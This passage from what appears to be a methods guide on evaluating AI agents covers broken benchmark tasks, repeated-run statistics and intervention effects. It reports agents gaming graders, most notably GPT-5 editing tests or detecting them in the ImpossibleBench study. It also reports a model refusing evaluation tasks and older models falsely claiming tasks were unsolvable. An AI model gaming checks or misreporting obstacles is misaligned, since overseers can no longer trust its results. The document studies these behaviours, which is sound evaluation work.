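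Discarding a good question does little harm when a machine can write thousands more. But in a study of why agents fail, the same rule would remove the hardest sound tasks. The first stage also shows only that the baseline model doesn't know the answer. The stronger agent may remember it, so its success would be weak evidence that the answer can be found by searching.

An agent can also pass by cheating. Among the Terminal-Bench 3 tasks without an honest pass, the audit found four that agents could pass only by getting around the grader. Before counting a pass as evidence that a task can be solved, someone should therefore read at least one passing trajectory and check that the agent used only what the task provides.

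### How broken tasks accumulate among failures

Even if few tasks in a pool are broken, they can account for most of an agent's failures. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tasks are broken and agents never pass them. An agent that passes 90% of the 900 sound tasks fails the other 90, so 100 of its 190 failures, or 53%, are on broken tasks.

More generally, let *b* be the share of tasks that are broken and *p* the agent's pass rate on the sound ones. All the broken tasks fail, along with a share (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*) of the whole pool that is sound. The broken share among the failures is therefore

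*b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*)).

| Pass rate on sound tasks | 5% of pool broken | 10% of pool broken | 30% of pool broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 7% | 14% | 38% |
| 60% | 12% | 22% | 52% |
| 90% | 34% | 53% | 81% |
| 98% | 72% | 85% | 96% |

The last column is close to OpenAI's estimate for SWE-Bench Pro. Down each column, agents improve and fail fewer of the sound tasks, but the number of broken tasks stays the same, so broken tasks make up a larger share of the failures. That share rises further if a study accepts only tasks that an agent has failed several times. A pool that was good enough for studying failures in 2024 may be a poor one for a 2026 agent, even if the pool hasn't changed.

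The formula assumes that agents never pass broken tasks, which is too pessimistic for some faults. Before repair, agents passed the 28 faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 about 35% of the time on average, and ten of the 28 had pass rates of 50% or more. If agents pass broken tasks at a rate *g*, *b* becomes *b*(1 − *g*) in the two places where it stands for broken failures. With *b* = 10% and *g* = 35%, the share of failures that come from broken tasks drops from 53% to 42% for an agent that passes 90% of the sound tasks, and from 85% to 78% for one that passes 98%, which is still a serious problem. Some broken tasks will also be among the agent's successes, where nobody may look for them.

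Broken tasks make interventions look less effective. If 60% of the failed tasks are broken and an intervention helps the agent solve half of the rest, its measured success rate will be only 20%. Researchers would need 250 failed tasks to have 100 on which the intervention could work.

Broken tasks can also distort a comparison between agents. Suppose 10% of the tasks in a pool are broken, and an intervention rescues half of any agent's failures on sound tasks. The intervention will appear to rescue 43% of all failures for an agent that passes 30% of the sound tasks, but only 24% for an agent that passes 90% of them. A researcher could easily conclude that the intervention helps weak agents more, when the only difference is the share of each agent's failures that are on broken tasks.

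### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was itself an attempt to remove broken tasks. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, drew its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Some of its tests rejected correct fixes, and some task descriptions were ambiguous. In 2024 OpenAI and software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 for SWE-bench Verified. Three engineers judged each task independently.

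By early 2026, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified had almost stopped rising, going from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. OpenAI had run o3 on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that the model didn't consistently solve. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

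They found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks (about 82). In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one task was to write a tool to read Python's type hints, but the tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description didn't mention. A working solution that called the function something else would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One such task came from a code change that fixed three separate bugs. The tests checked all three although the description mentioned only one, so models often fixed that bug and still failed. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

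The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with. The 82 faulty tasks make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark, and the true share may be higher because the audit left out the other 362 tasks. Faulty tasks could still account for most of a high-scoring agent's failures. An agent that scored 80.9% would have failed about 95 of the 500 tasks. If those included all 82 faulty ones, only about 13 failures would be left for studying what the agent couldn't do.

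Agents did pass some of the faulty tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the release notes of Django, the project the task came from. It had probably learned about the parameter in training, which let it meet a requirement it couldn't have worked out from the task.

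OpenAI then tested for such memorization more widely. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, reference fix and tests, and had it question three other models over 15 turns to test whether they could reproduce this material. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of the original fix or description for some tasks, in some cases word for word. Because GPT-5 had been given the solutions, its questions could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check for this in the strongest cases. The experiment shows that the models had been trained on at least some of the material, but not how many of their passes depended on it.

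A success on a task like the Django one shows that a model with the right memory can pass, but not that the task is fair. Such a success could also mislead an intervention study. A prompt that encouraged the agent to recall later versions of the software might turn many failures on this benchmark into passes but not help the agent work on a company's private code. When an agent passes a task that reviewers thought impossible, its trajectory may show where the missing detail came from.

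The audit also shows that careful review guarantees little, since three engineers had already reviewed each of the 500 tasks. OpenAI responded by recommending SWE-Bench Pro instead, and audited that benchmark about five months later.

### No passes in 100 runs

Many teams look for broken tasks among those that agents never pass. Anthropic's guide says that, with frontier models, no passes in 100 runs is "most often a signal of a broken task, not an incapable agent", and treats this as a reason to recheck the task description and the grader. The guide gives no data for this rule and doesn't suggest discarding such tasks automatically.

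A hundred independent failures rule out all but very low pass rates. An agent with a true pass rate of 3% would fail all 100 runs only about 5% of the time, though at 1% it would do so 37% of the time. But as Anthropic's guide points out, runs are not independent if the same memory limit or missing file stops every one, so a hundred such failures provide little more evidence than one.

Whether the task is probably broken depends on how many sound tasks are also beyond the agent. Let *h* be the share of sound tasks that would show no passes in 100 runs. If broken tasks never pass, their share among the tasks with no passes is

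*b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)*h*).

With 10% of the pool broken, this is 92% when *h* is 1% and 27% when *h* is 30%. It exceeds half only when *h* is below about 11%. The rule should therefore work well for strong agents on ordinary tasks, and badly for weak agents or for tasks designed to be as hard as possible.

The evidence from Terminal-Bench fits this. In version 2.0, three of the repaired tasks had pass rates of 0% across all the agents tested. After repair, the rates rose to 6.7%, 23.3% and 53.3%, so at least one agent could solve each task once it was fixed. The evidence is much less clear for version 3, which is intended to contain tasks that current models can't solve. Of 639 tasks, 125 had no honest pass. The audit sorted these 125 as follows:

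| Result of the audit | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Reference solution worked, and no fault found | 78 |
| Reference solution failed | 14 |
| Infrastructure caused at least half of the failures | 8 |
| Passable only by getting around the grader | 4 |
| Not enough evidence that the task is solvable | 21 |

The audit found faults in 26 of the 125 tasks. If all 21 uncertain tasks were also broken, the total would be 47, or 38%, well short of "most often". But a task needed only a working reference solution to count among the other 78, and every task in SWE-bench Verified has one. If the 21 uncertain tasks were broken and at least 16 of the 78 had hidden faults, such as tests that reject other correct approaches, most of the 125 would be broken. The tasks also averaged only about 33 ordinary runs each. An agent with a 5% chance of passing would fail 33 times in a row 18% of the time, so some of the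 125 might have had a pass in 100 runs.

A strict version of the rule could exclude tasks like iron-codex, one of the 78. Agents failed it in all 33 attempts, but its reference solution passes and infrastructure problems did not account for most of the failures. The median failed run produced about 275,000 tokens of output, so the agents weren't simply giving up. Removing such tasks would leave a study with the failures closest to success, making an intervention look more effective than it is.

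When the agent is weak, a lack of passes is even less evidence that a task can't be solved. The small coding agent in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* failed all eight of its runs on each of 83 of the 128 tasks. Changed versions of the agent then made another 664 runs on those 83 tasks and passed ten, on seven of the tasks. The unchanged agent might have done just as well with more runs, since an agent with a 10% chance of passing a task fails it eight times in a row 43% of the time. The paper therefore doesn't credit the changes with any of the seven.

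Checking only the tasks that no agent passes also misses many faulty tasks, because agents sometimes pass them. One Terminal-Bench 2.0 task had a pass rate of 5% before its tests were corrected and 80% afterwards. Among tasks that reviewers rejected for Terminal-Bench 3, the average pass rate was 17% for those with ambiguous or incomplete instructions and 41% for those with graders that agents could trick. These figures are approximate, because a language model assigned the reasons for rejection from the reviewers' discussions.

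Researchers should investigate a task with no passes before removing it. The easiest checks are to rerun the reference solution in the study's environment and to see whether the failed runs reached the actual problem. *Good Benchmarks* recommends looking for what the failures have in common, such as several agents giving the same wrong answer, which may mean that the task description led them to it. If every agent fails for a reason other than the intended difficulty, either the task or the claim about what it tests needs to change. A stronger agent or a longer time limit may produce a first success. If it is still unclear whether the task can be solved, someone can try to solve it by hand.

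*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* proposes another test but does not carry it out. Researchers would add hints in small steps while keeping everything else the same. If a minor hint reliably turned failure into success, the original task may have lacked some information. If the agent needed detailed guidance, the difficulty would more likely be real. A task that remains doubtful after these checks can stay in a separate group labelled unresolved.

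### Failures caused by the way the agent was run

A sound task can also go unsolved because the agent hardly attempted it. The UK AI Security Institute examined 6,390 transcripts in which nine models each made ten attempts at 71 cybersecurity tasks. One model refused to engage in about 30% of its runs. In those runs, 95% of its messages were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", which it usually entered with the tool for submitting answers. These failures don't show whether the tasks were solvable or whether the model could have solved them.

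On ten unsolved tasks, three of the older models made an attempt and then gave up. They spent 20–60% of their messages claiming that the task couldn't be solved with the information provided, asking for more information, or telling the user what to do. The newest model from each of the two developers almost never did this on the same tasks. An agent's claim that a task is impossible is therefore a reason to check the task, but only weak evidence that it can't be solved.

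The institute mentions one definition of a *spurious failure* as a failure that would disappear with slightly more effort to get good work out of the model. METR had used a similar distinction in 2024, when it sorted 152 failed runs by GPT-4o into real and spurious failures. A spurious failure is a reason to improve the prompt or scaffold and run the task again. Removing the task would be a mistake, since there may be nothing wrong with it.

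### Deliberately unsolvable tasks

Some studies need tasks that nobody can complete, to test whether an agent refuses the request, admits that it has failed, or cheats. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) creates such tasks in four ways. It makes a request depend on private information the agent can't get, adds contradictory constraints, removes a tool the agent needs and can't replace, or takes away an image with necessary details the agent can't find elsewhere. The benchmark also has solvable tasks in which a tool is broken but another one does the same job under a different name. An agent that refused those would be wrong.

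The grader for an unsolvable task has to check for the desired response, because otherwise an agent can pass by doing nothing. Doing nothing counts as success on 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent that returns nothing therefore beats a GPT-4o agent on the airline tasks, where the GPT-4o agent scored 35%. On a set like this, an intervention that made an agent give up more often could raise its score.

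In studies of cheating, a pass can be evidence that the agent cheated rather than that it solved the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests of existing programming tasks so that they contradicted the description. One version changed a single expected result, and the other added a test that conflicted with an existing one. Agents were told to follow the description, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. They could pass only by violating the description, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognised them. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed result and 54% of those with conflicting tests.

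When a task is made impossible on purpose, the reference solution should fail along with the empty one. Among the variants made from SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues removed 8.8% of those with one changed result and 3.4% of those with conflicting tests because one of the two solutions passed. They also dropped tasks whose original solution didn't work in their environment, because they couldn't have known whether their change to the tests made those tasks impossible.

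Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, because an agent can't tailor its code to tests it has never seen. When agents could instead stop and flag the task for a person, GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9%. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%, while the rate for Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.

Mixing these tasks with ordinary ones would hide such an improvement or even make it look like a loss. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible and GPT-5's pass rate on them fell from 54% to 9%, its overall score would drop by 4.5 points even though its behaviour had improved. Unsolvable tasks therefore need to be scored separately, with a grader that recognises an honest refusal.

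Tasks that are broken by accident are a poor substitute for tasks made impossible on purpose, because nobody has confirmed that they can't be passed honestly. An agent that passes one may have guessed or remembered a missing detail, as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only`. Counting such a pass as cheating would be as misleading as counting a failure on the same task as a lack of ability.

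## Sorting tasks by repeated runs into passed, failed and mixed

After setting aside the broken tasks, a team can run the unchanged agent several times on each remaining task and sort the tasks into three groups. A task is *reliably passed* if the agent passes it in all or nearly all of a stated number of runs, *reliably failed* if the agent fails it in all or nearly all of them, and *mixed* otherwise.

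One run isn't enough to sort a task as passed, failed or mixed, because a tiny difference between runs can decide the result. Bjarnason and colleagues traced a case in which an agent had to add a method to a Django class. In two runs at temperature zero, the model's first 93 tokens were identical. One run then continued with "Let me search for" the class and the other with "Let me check" the source code. In the first run, the agent looked in a single file and put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory and passed.

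Two runs may not be enough either. On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work in business software, the models Gemini and Doubao both scored 0.10 in each of their first two runs. In the third, Gemini scored 0.70 and Doubao scored 0.10 again.

### Two measures of repeated success

*pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* runs passes, and *pass^k* is the probability that all *k* pass. If a task has *c* passes in *n* runs, the usual estimates are

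pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. A task with 8 passes in 10 runs has a pass@5 of 100%, since any five of the runs include a pass, and a pass^5 of 56/252, or 22%.

A task that the agent reliably passes has a high pass^k (the chance that all *k* runs pass), and one that it reliably fails has a low pass@k (the chance that at least one of *k* runs passes). When *k* is large enough, a mixed task has a high pass@k and a low pass^k. If every task in a pool is run *n* times, pass@n minus pass^n is the share of tasks that the agent both passed and failed.

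Papers sometimes confuse pass@k with pass^k. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a pass@1 of 0.68 and a "pass@8" of 0.51. Extra attempts can't make at least one success less likely, so the second figure must be pass^8.

An average pass rate is not enough to calculate either measure. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), the model Qwen3.8-27B passed 51.7% of its runs on 507 business tasks, with 20 runs per task. If every task had that pass rate, the agent would almost never pass all 20 runs of a task. It passed all 20 on 10.9% of the tasks, because some tasks were much easier for it than others.

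### How often agents both pass and fail a task

The size of the mixed group varies widely between studies. Shen and colleagues ran a coding agent on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent based on GPT-5 on the desktop benchmark OSWorld. *Bank-World* (2026) tests agents on 25 banking tasks.

| Study | Model | Runs per task | Never passed | Passed and failed | Always passed |
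| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shen and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | 8 | 19% | 30% | 51% |
| *Bank-World* | Claude Opus | 8 | 32% | 44% | 24% |
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | GPT-5 | 10 | 22% | 42% | 36% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 11% | 78% | 11% |

Some of the difference comes from the number of runs, since more runs make a mixed result more likely. An agent with a true pass rate of 95% on a task has a 66% chance of passing all 8 of 8 runs, but only a 36% chance of passing all 20 of 20. Even three runs can produce many mixed tasks, though. In *RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026), models in the middle of the ranking had mixed results on 33–39% of the ride-hailing tasks over three attempts.

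A stable overall score can hide varying results on individual tasks. *EvoWeb* (2026) repeated a web-programming benchmark three times. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, and 0.004 for Claude Fable 5. Lucky and unlucky results on individual tasks partly cancel in an average, so an agent with a 50% chance of passing each of 500 tasks would have a standard deviation of only 2.2 percentage points in its total score.

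With only one task, variation between runs can't be averaged out across tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, gave one machine-learning task to six pairings of agent and model, 52 times each. The task was to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and the score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Scores from identical runs typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the average scores of the best and worst pairings. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead 28–44% of the time.

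### Causes of inconsistency on OSWorld

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested three explanations for inconsistent results: chance during execution, ambiguous instructions, and plans that vary from run to run. For each condition, they compared three runs of each task with three baseline runs. Most baseline runs used the original condition. For tests of plans drawn from earlier runs, the baseline used the clarified instructions without a plan.

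They needed to compare each task with itself, because labels based on three runs change easily. An agent with a true pass rate of 80% on a task passes all three runs only about half the time, so two identical sets of runs often give different labels. These accidental changes should go in both directions about equally. If *b* tasks become consistently passed and *c* tasks stop being so, McNemar's test measures the imbalance with

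χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

A second test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, compares the number of passes per task, so it also detects an improvement from one pass to two.

The table gives the share of tasks that each model passed in all three runs.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the environment | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
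| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Clarified, with a plan from earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| Clarified, with a refined plan | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

Removing randomness from the models did not make them consistent. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues set the temperature to zero on three smaller models and used software that prevents other requests on the same server from affecting the output. The share of tasks passed in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. Cosmetic changes to the environment reduced the number of tasks Claude passed consistently by a net 20, a statistically significant loss.

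Clarifying the instructions had a larger effect, with a net gain of 48 consistently passed tasks for GPT-5 and 22 for Claude. One original instruction asked the agent to add the researcher Yann LeCun to a table using Google Scholar. The clarified version specified which citation figures to use and how to choose his top cited work. A language model wrote these clarifications from the grading code, with some human corrections, so they supplied requirements missing from the original instructions. Some mixed tasks may therefore be faulty, and the agent sometimes passes them by guessing the unstated requirements. Comparing a passing run with a failing one can show whether they differ in skill or only in how the agent interpreted the request.

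The evidence on plans is weaker. Plans drawn from earlier runs helped GPT-5 and Kimi, but Claude was less consistent with them than with the clarified instructions alone, significantly so at first. These plans also contained information about what had worked, which could explain the gains even if variation in plans had not caused the inconsistency. The three smaller models also ran at temperature zero with a fixed plan written before any runs. Compared with temperature zero alone, the share of tasks passed in all three runs rose from 16.6% to 21.9% for Qwen and from 18.0% to 18.8% for OpenCUA, but fell from 20.5% to 16.9% for UI-TARS.

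### What a row of failures can show

If the runs are independent, an agent with true pass rate *p* on a task fails all *n* runs with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At *p* = 30%, this probability is 34% for three runs and 3% for ten. Three failures are therefore weak evidence that the agent can't do the task.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the true pass rate after *n* runs without a pass. The 95% limit is the value of *p* at which *n* straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

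(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

By the same reasoning, an unbroken row of passes gives a lower limit of 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Runs | No passes: true pass rate at most | One pass: at most | All passes: at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 45% | 66% | 55% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% | 74% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% | 86% |
| 64 | 5% | 7% | 95% |

An agent that passes a task in ten out of ten runs could still fail it in one run out of four over the long term. If a study uses reliably passed tasks to look for harm from an intervention, some of the failures it finds might have happened anyway.

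Shen and colleagues use such a limit. They restart an agent from points within a failed run to find where it lost its chance of success, and they count a point as lost only if the upper limit on the pass rate from there is below 15%. With 24 restarts, their slightly less strict formula gives a limit of 10% if none succeed and 19% if one does.

These figures are upper limits, not best estimates. If a pool has few tasks with middling pass rates, most tasks with no passes will have true pass rates well below the limit. In Shen and colleagues' pool, only 21 of the 150 tasks passed between two and six times out of eight.

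### Choosing the cut-offs

Moving a cut-off by a single run can change the groups a lot. If a task counts as failed only when none of its 8 runs succeed, and as passed only when all 8 do, Shen and colleagues' pool has 28 failed, 45 mixed and 77 passed tasks. Their own rule allows one exception, which changes the counts to 36, 21 and 93 and moves more than half of the mixed tasks into the other two groups.

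To see which rule makes fewer mistakes, suppose a pool has 100 tasks with a true pass rate of 0%, 100 with 5% and 100 with 20%. A study wants the first 200 in its failed group and the last 100 outside it. On average, the rules make these errors:

| Rule for "reliably failed" | 20% tasks wrongly included | 0% and 5% tasks wrongly left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 10 | 11 | 40 |
| At most 1 of 10 | 38 | 9 |
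| 0 of 20 | 1 | 64 |
| At most 1 of 20 | 7 | 26 |

With ten runs, each rule misplaces about 50 of the 300 tasks. Requiring no passes keeps most of the tasks the agent can sometimes solve out of the failed group, but also excludes many that it almost never solves. Allowing one pass has the opposite effect. Doubling the runs to 20 while still requiring no passes excludes even more of the tasks the agent solves 5% of the time, because each extra run is another chance for a rare pass. Allowing at most one pass in 20 runs gives the fewest errors overall.

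By symmetry, the errors are the same for reliably passed tasks with true pass rates of 100%, 95% and 80%. The numbers depend on the pool of tasks, and a pool with many tasks near a cut-off will produce more errors.

Grading errors are a reason to allow an exception. If a grader wrongly passes 2% of failed runs, a task that the agent never solves will still appear to pass at least once in ten runs 18% of the time. Graders that use language models can also be inconsistent. Han and colleagues found that repeated verdicts on the same run differed in 2–3% of cases even at temperature zero, so they take a majority of three verdicts from each model. Tests that execute code may be more consistent. Shen and colleagues found no disagreements when they regraded 46 code changes.

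Even after eight runs, a task near a cut-off could easily get a different label if the runs were repeated. Shen and colleagues took tasks with two to six passes out of eight and ran the agent from the start eight more times for each failed run they studied. The estimated pass rates ranged from 5% to 100%, which they attribute to the small number of runs and to how they fitted the estimates. A team that chooses tasks with no passes should likewise expect the agent to pass some of them in later runs without any help.

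A team can stop running a task early once the remaining runs can't change its label. Suppose each task gets 10 runs, and the failed group allows at most one pass and the passed group at most one failure. A task with two passes and two failures is then already mixed, so the team can skip the rest. Adding runs only until a task gets the label the team hoped for is riskier, so the team should set the maximum number of runs in advance.

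### When runs are not independent

*Bank-World* points out that pass^k predicts the success of new runs only if the runs are independent and have the same chance of passing. The limits above hold only under the same conditions.

A temporary fault can cause runs made close together to fail together. Suppose an agent has a true pass rate of 50% on a task, but on one day in ten a server problem makes every run fail. Ten runs on the same day will all fail about 10% of the time, compared with 0.1% if the servers always worked. If the team spreads the runs over ten days with independent faults, the chance that all ten fail is about 0.25%. Spreading the runs out makes ten failures out of ten less likely and the pattern easier to notice, although the fault can still make some runs fail.

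Leftover state from one run can also affect the next. If the first run cancels an order and the second starts with the changed database, the second agent may pass by doing nothing, or fail because it can't find an order to cancel. Li and colleagues therefore reset the task for every attempt and don't allow attempts to share database rows, stored tool data or side effects. The agent's history needs resetting too, or the agent may learn from the earlier attempt.

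The system behind a hosted model can change during a study. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed their agent versions and model names but couldn't control which build of a model the provider was running, how busy its servers were, or where it sent each request. If a team runs all its repeats of one task in the morning and those of another in the evening, such a change could look like a difference between the tasks. Running every task once before repeating any of them avoids this.

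When an outage spoils a run, the team needs a rule for replacing it. *ThunderSync* (2026), a study of faster training for agents, records infrastructure failures separately and allows a new attempt only when such a fault invalidated the old one, which stays in the records. Mistakes, refusals and exhausted budgets still count as failures. Without such a rule, researchers might rerun odd-looking failures but accept odd-looking passes, which would move tasks towards the passed group.

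### When to measure the labels again

A label describes how one agent performs on a task under particular conditions. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, the coding model Devstral-2 passed 63.5% of its runs on SWE-bench Verified with one scaffold and 34.9% with another. That is a difference of about 143 passes in each round of 500 tasks, so many labels from the first scaffold would be wrong for the second. Temperature can matter too, as DeepSWE-preview passed 31.4% of its runs at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero with the same scaffold.

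Task labels don't carry over between models, and a model that is inconsistent on some tasks may be consistent on others. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests decisions in multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash was inconsistent on tasks where it should stop and more consistent on tasks where it should go ahead, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the reverse pattern.

A task's label also depends on the step limit. Shen and colleagues define a task's pass rate for a given agent and a limit of 100 steps. Their median run took 58 steps, so a limit of 50 would cut off more than half of the runs unless the agent took fewer steps. Some reliably passed tasks could then become mixed or reliably failed, even with the same model and task.

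A team should store each task's label (passed, failed or mixed) with the versions of the model, scaffold, task and grader, the instructions, tools, temperature and limits, and the dates of the runs. If any of these settings changes, the team should measure the labels again. Adding the intervention under study doesn't require new labels, because the labels are meant to describe the agent without it. A hosted model may change without notice, so the team can rerun the agent with the recorded settings on a random sample of tasks from each group just before the experiment. If several tasks that the agent used to pass every time now fail, the old labels are no longer reliable.

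## How the mix of passed, failed and mixed tasks changes the measured effect

If an agent's true pass rate on a task is *p*, an intervention can raise that rate by at most 1 − *p* and lower it by at most *p*. A task that the agent always fails can therefore show only an intervention's benefits, and a task that it always passes can show only the harm. A study that uses only tasks the agent never passes could report a gain for an intervention that makes the agent fail half of the tasks it usually passes.

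These limits can rule out a significant result before a study begins. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) tested methods that estimate a language model's confidence in an answer and replace the answer when confidence is low. A replacement can raise the score only if the original answer was wrong. On one set of arithmetic problems, the replacement step could reach only four wrong answers, but the significance test required at least six changed outcomes, so even a perfect method could not have produced a significant result.

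When a study runs each task once with an intervention and once without it, at least six outcomes must change for the effect to be significant at the usual 5% threshold. This minimum comes from treating each changed outcome as a coin toss. Five changes in the same direction have a two-sided probability of 6.25%, and six have 3.1%. If the agent passes 45 of 50 tasks without the intervention, only five can change from fail to pass, so the study can't show a significant gain.

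### The average depends on the mix

Let *w₁*, *w₂* and *w₃* be the shares of reliably failed, mixed and reliably passed tasks in a study, and let *e₁*, *e₂* and *e₃* be the average effects of the intervention in the three groups. The average effect over the whole study is

*E* = *w₁e₁* + *w₂e₂* + *w₃e₃*.

Take an invented intervention that adds 15 points on reliably failed tasks, adds 5 on mixed tasks and costs 10 on reliably passed ones.

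| Failed / mixed / passed | Calculation | Average effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% / 10% / 10% | 12 + 0.5 − 1 | +11.5 points |
| One third each | 5 + 1.7 − 3.3 | +3.3 points |
| 10% / 10% / 80% | 1.5 + 0.5 − 8 | −6 points |

Three teams could correctly report a large gain, a small gain and a loss for the same intervention if their task sets had different shares of passed, failed and mixed tasks. If mixed tasks stay at 10% of the set, the average effect changes sign when failed tasks make up 34%.

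The mix varies enough between real studies to change the measured effect. The invented intervention would gain 4.6 points with Claude Opus's mix on *Bank-World*, where failed tasks outnumbered passed ones, but lose 0.8 points with the mix in Shen and colleagues' pool, where the agent reliably passed about half of the tasks. The mix also depends on the agent. A strong agent may pass most of the tasks that a weak one fails, so an intervention could seem to stop working as agents improve, even if its effect on each group of tasks stayed the same.

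In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified and kept its 45 hardest tasks separate from the rest. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the scaffold OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks but only by 1.8 points on the other 445. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed by about 4 points on the hard tasks and 9 on the others, where the agent had more successes to lose. Liu and Han connect this deficit to OpenCode not continuing responses that hit the output limit.

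This evidence is suggestive at best. Liu and Han grouped the tasks by how long people estimated each would take, which only roughly predicts which ones an agent passes. The 14-point lead was also the largest of 21 differences on the hard tasks, so some of it is probably luck.

### Counting rescue and harm separately

An average effect near zero can mean that an intervention does nothing or that it helps and harms equally often. The average is the rate of *rescues* (runs that would have failed but pass because of the intervention) minus the rate of *harms* (runs that would have passed but fail because of it).

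Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, counted the two separately by branching runs. Their agent, based on the model Qwen3-14B, carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. At a chosen point, they split each run into two branches that started from the same state. One continued unchanged, and in the other the agent took an extra look at its surroundings, which they call a refresh. Because the branches shared the same history and the model always chose its most likely output, they attributed any difference in outcome to the refresh.

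The study began with 93 tasks that the agent had passed. The refresh turned six of these passes into failures, an effect of −6.45 percentage points. It couldn't turn any failures into passes, because every unchanged branch passed. The study then added 13 tasks that the agent had failed, and the refresh turned two of them into passes. The average effect over all 106 tasks was (2 − 6)/106, or −3.77 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero for the 93 passed tasks, but ran from −9.43 to +0.94 for all 106.

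The refresh harmed 6% of the passed tasks and rescued 15% of the failed ones. If those rates held in a set with equal numbers of each, the average effect would be +4.5 points, and the refresh would look useful. But that estimate is too uncertain to rely on, because 2 rescues among 13 failed tasks are compatible with a true rescue rate anywhere from about 2% to 45%.

Xiao and colleagues also tested the refresh after showing the agent an outdated observation. An immediate refresh produced 17 rescues and 10 harms, for an average effect of +6.6 points. The average hides the fact that the refresh changed the outcome of a quarter of the tasks. They used their paired results to train a rule for deciding when to refresh. On 75 new tasks, each run under four conditions, the rule triggered a refresh in 16% of the runs and produced 11 rescues and 2 harms, raising the overall success rate from 70.3%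 to 73.3%.

Branching can show whether a change rescued or harmed a particular run only if the unchanged branch would end the same way every time. Most agents vary between runs, so two branches can differ by chance. A study therefore needs a no-op replay (a branch restored and continued with nothing changed) as a control.

With such an agent, pass rates alone can't separate rescue from harm on mixed tasks. If a task has a 50% pass rate with and without an intervention, the intervention may have changed nothing, or it may have rescued up to half the runs and harmed just as many. Tasks with pass rates near 0% or 100% have almost no such ambiguity, because nearly all the change must be in one direction. A study that estimates rescue and harm separately should therefore include reliably failed and reliably passed tasks.

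### The case for mixed tasks

Mixed tasks are the best place to detect a small general improvement. The *log-odds* of success are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which can take any value, unlike a pass rate. Suppose an intervention adds a small amount *d* to the log-odds on every task. The pass rate then rises by about *d p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is 50%. The variance of a single run is *p*(1 − *p*), so its standard deviation is the square root of that. Dividing the rise by the standard deviation gives

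*d* √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

The noise is also largest at 50%, but the signal grows faster than the noise as *p* approaches 50%. The table uses *d* = 0.4. Its last column gives the number of runs needed in each condition, with and without the intervention, for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level.

| Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Rise | Runs needed in each arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
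| 50% | 59.9% | 9.9 points | about 400 |
| 90% | 93.1% | 3.1 points | about 1,300 |
| 98% | 98.7% | 0.7 points | about 6,100 |

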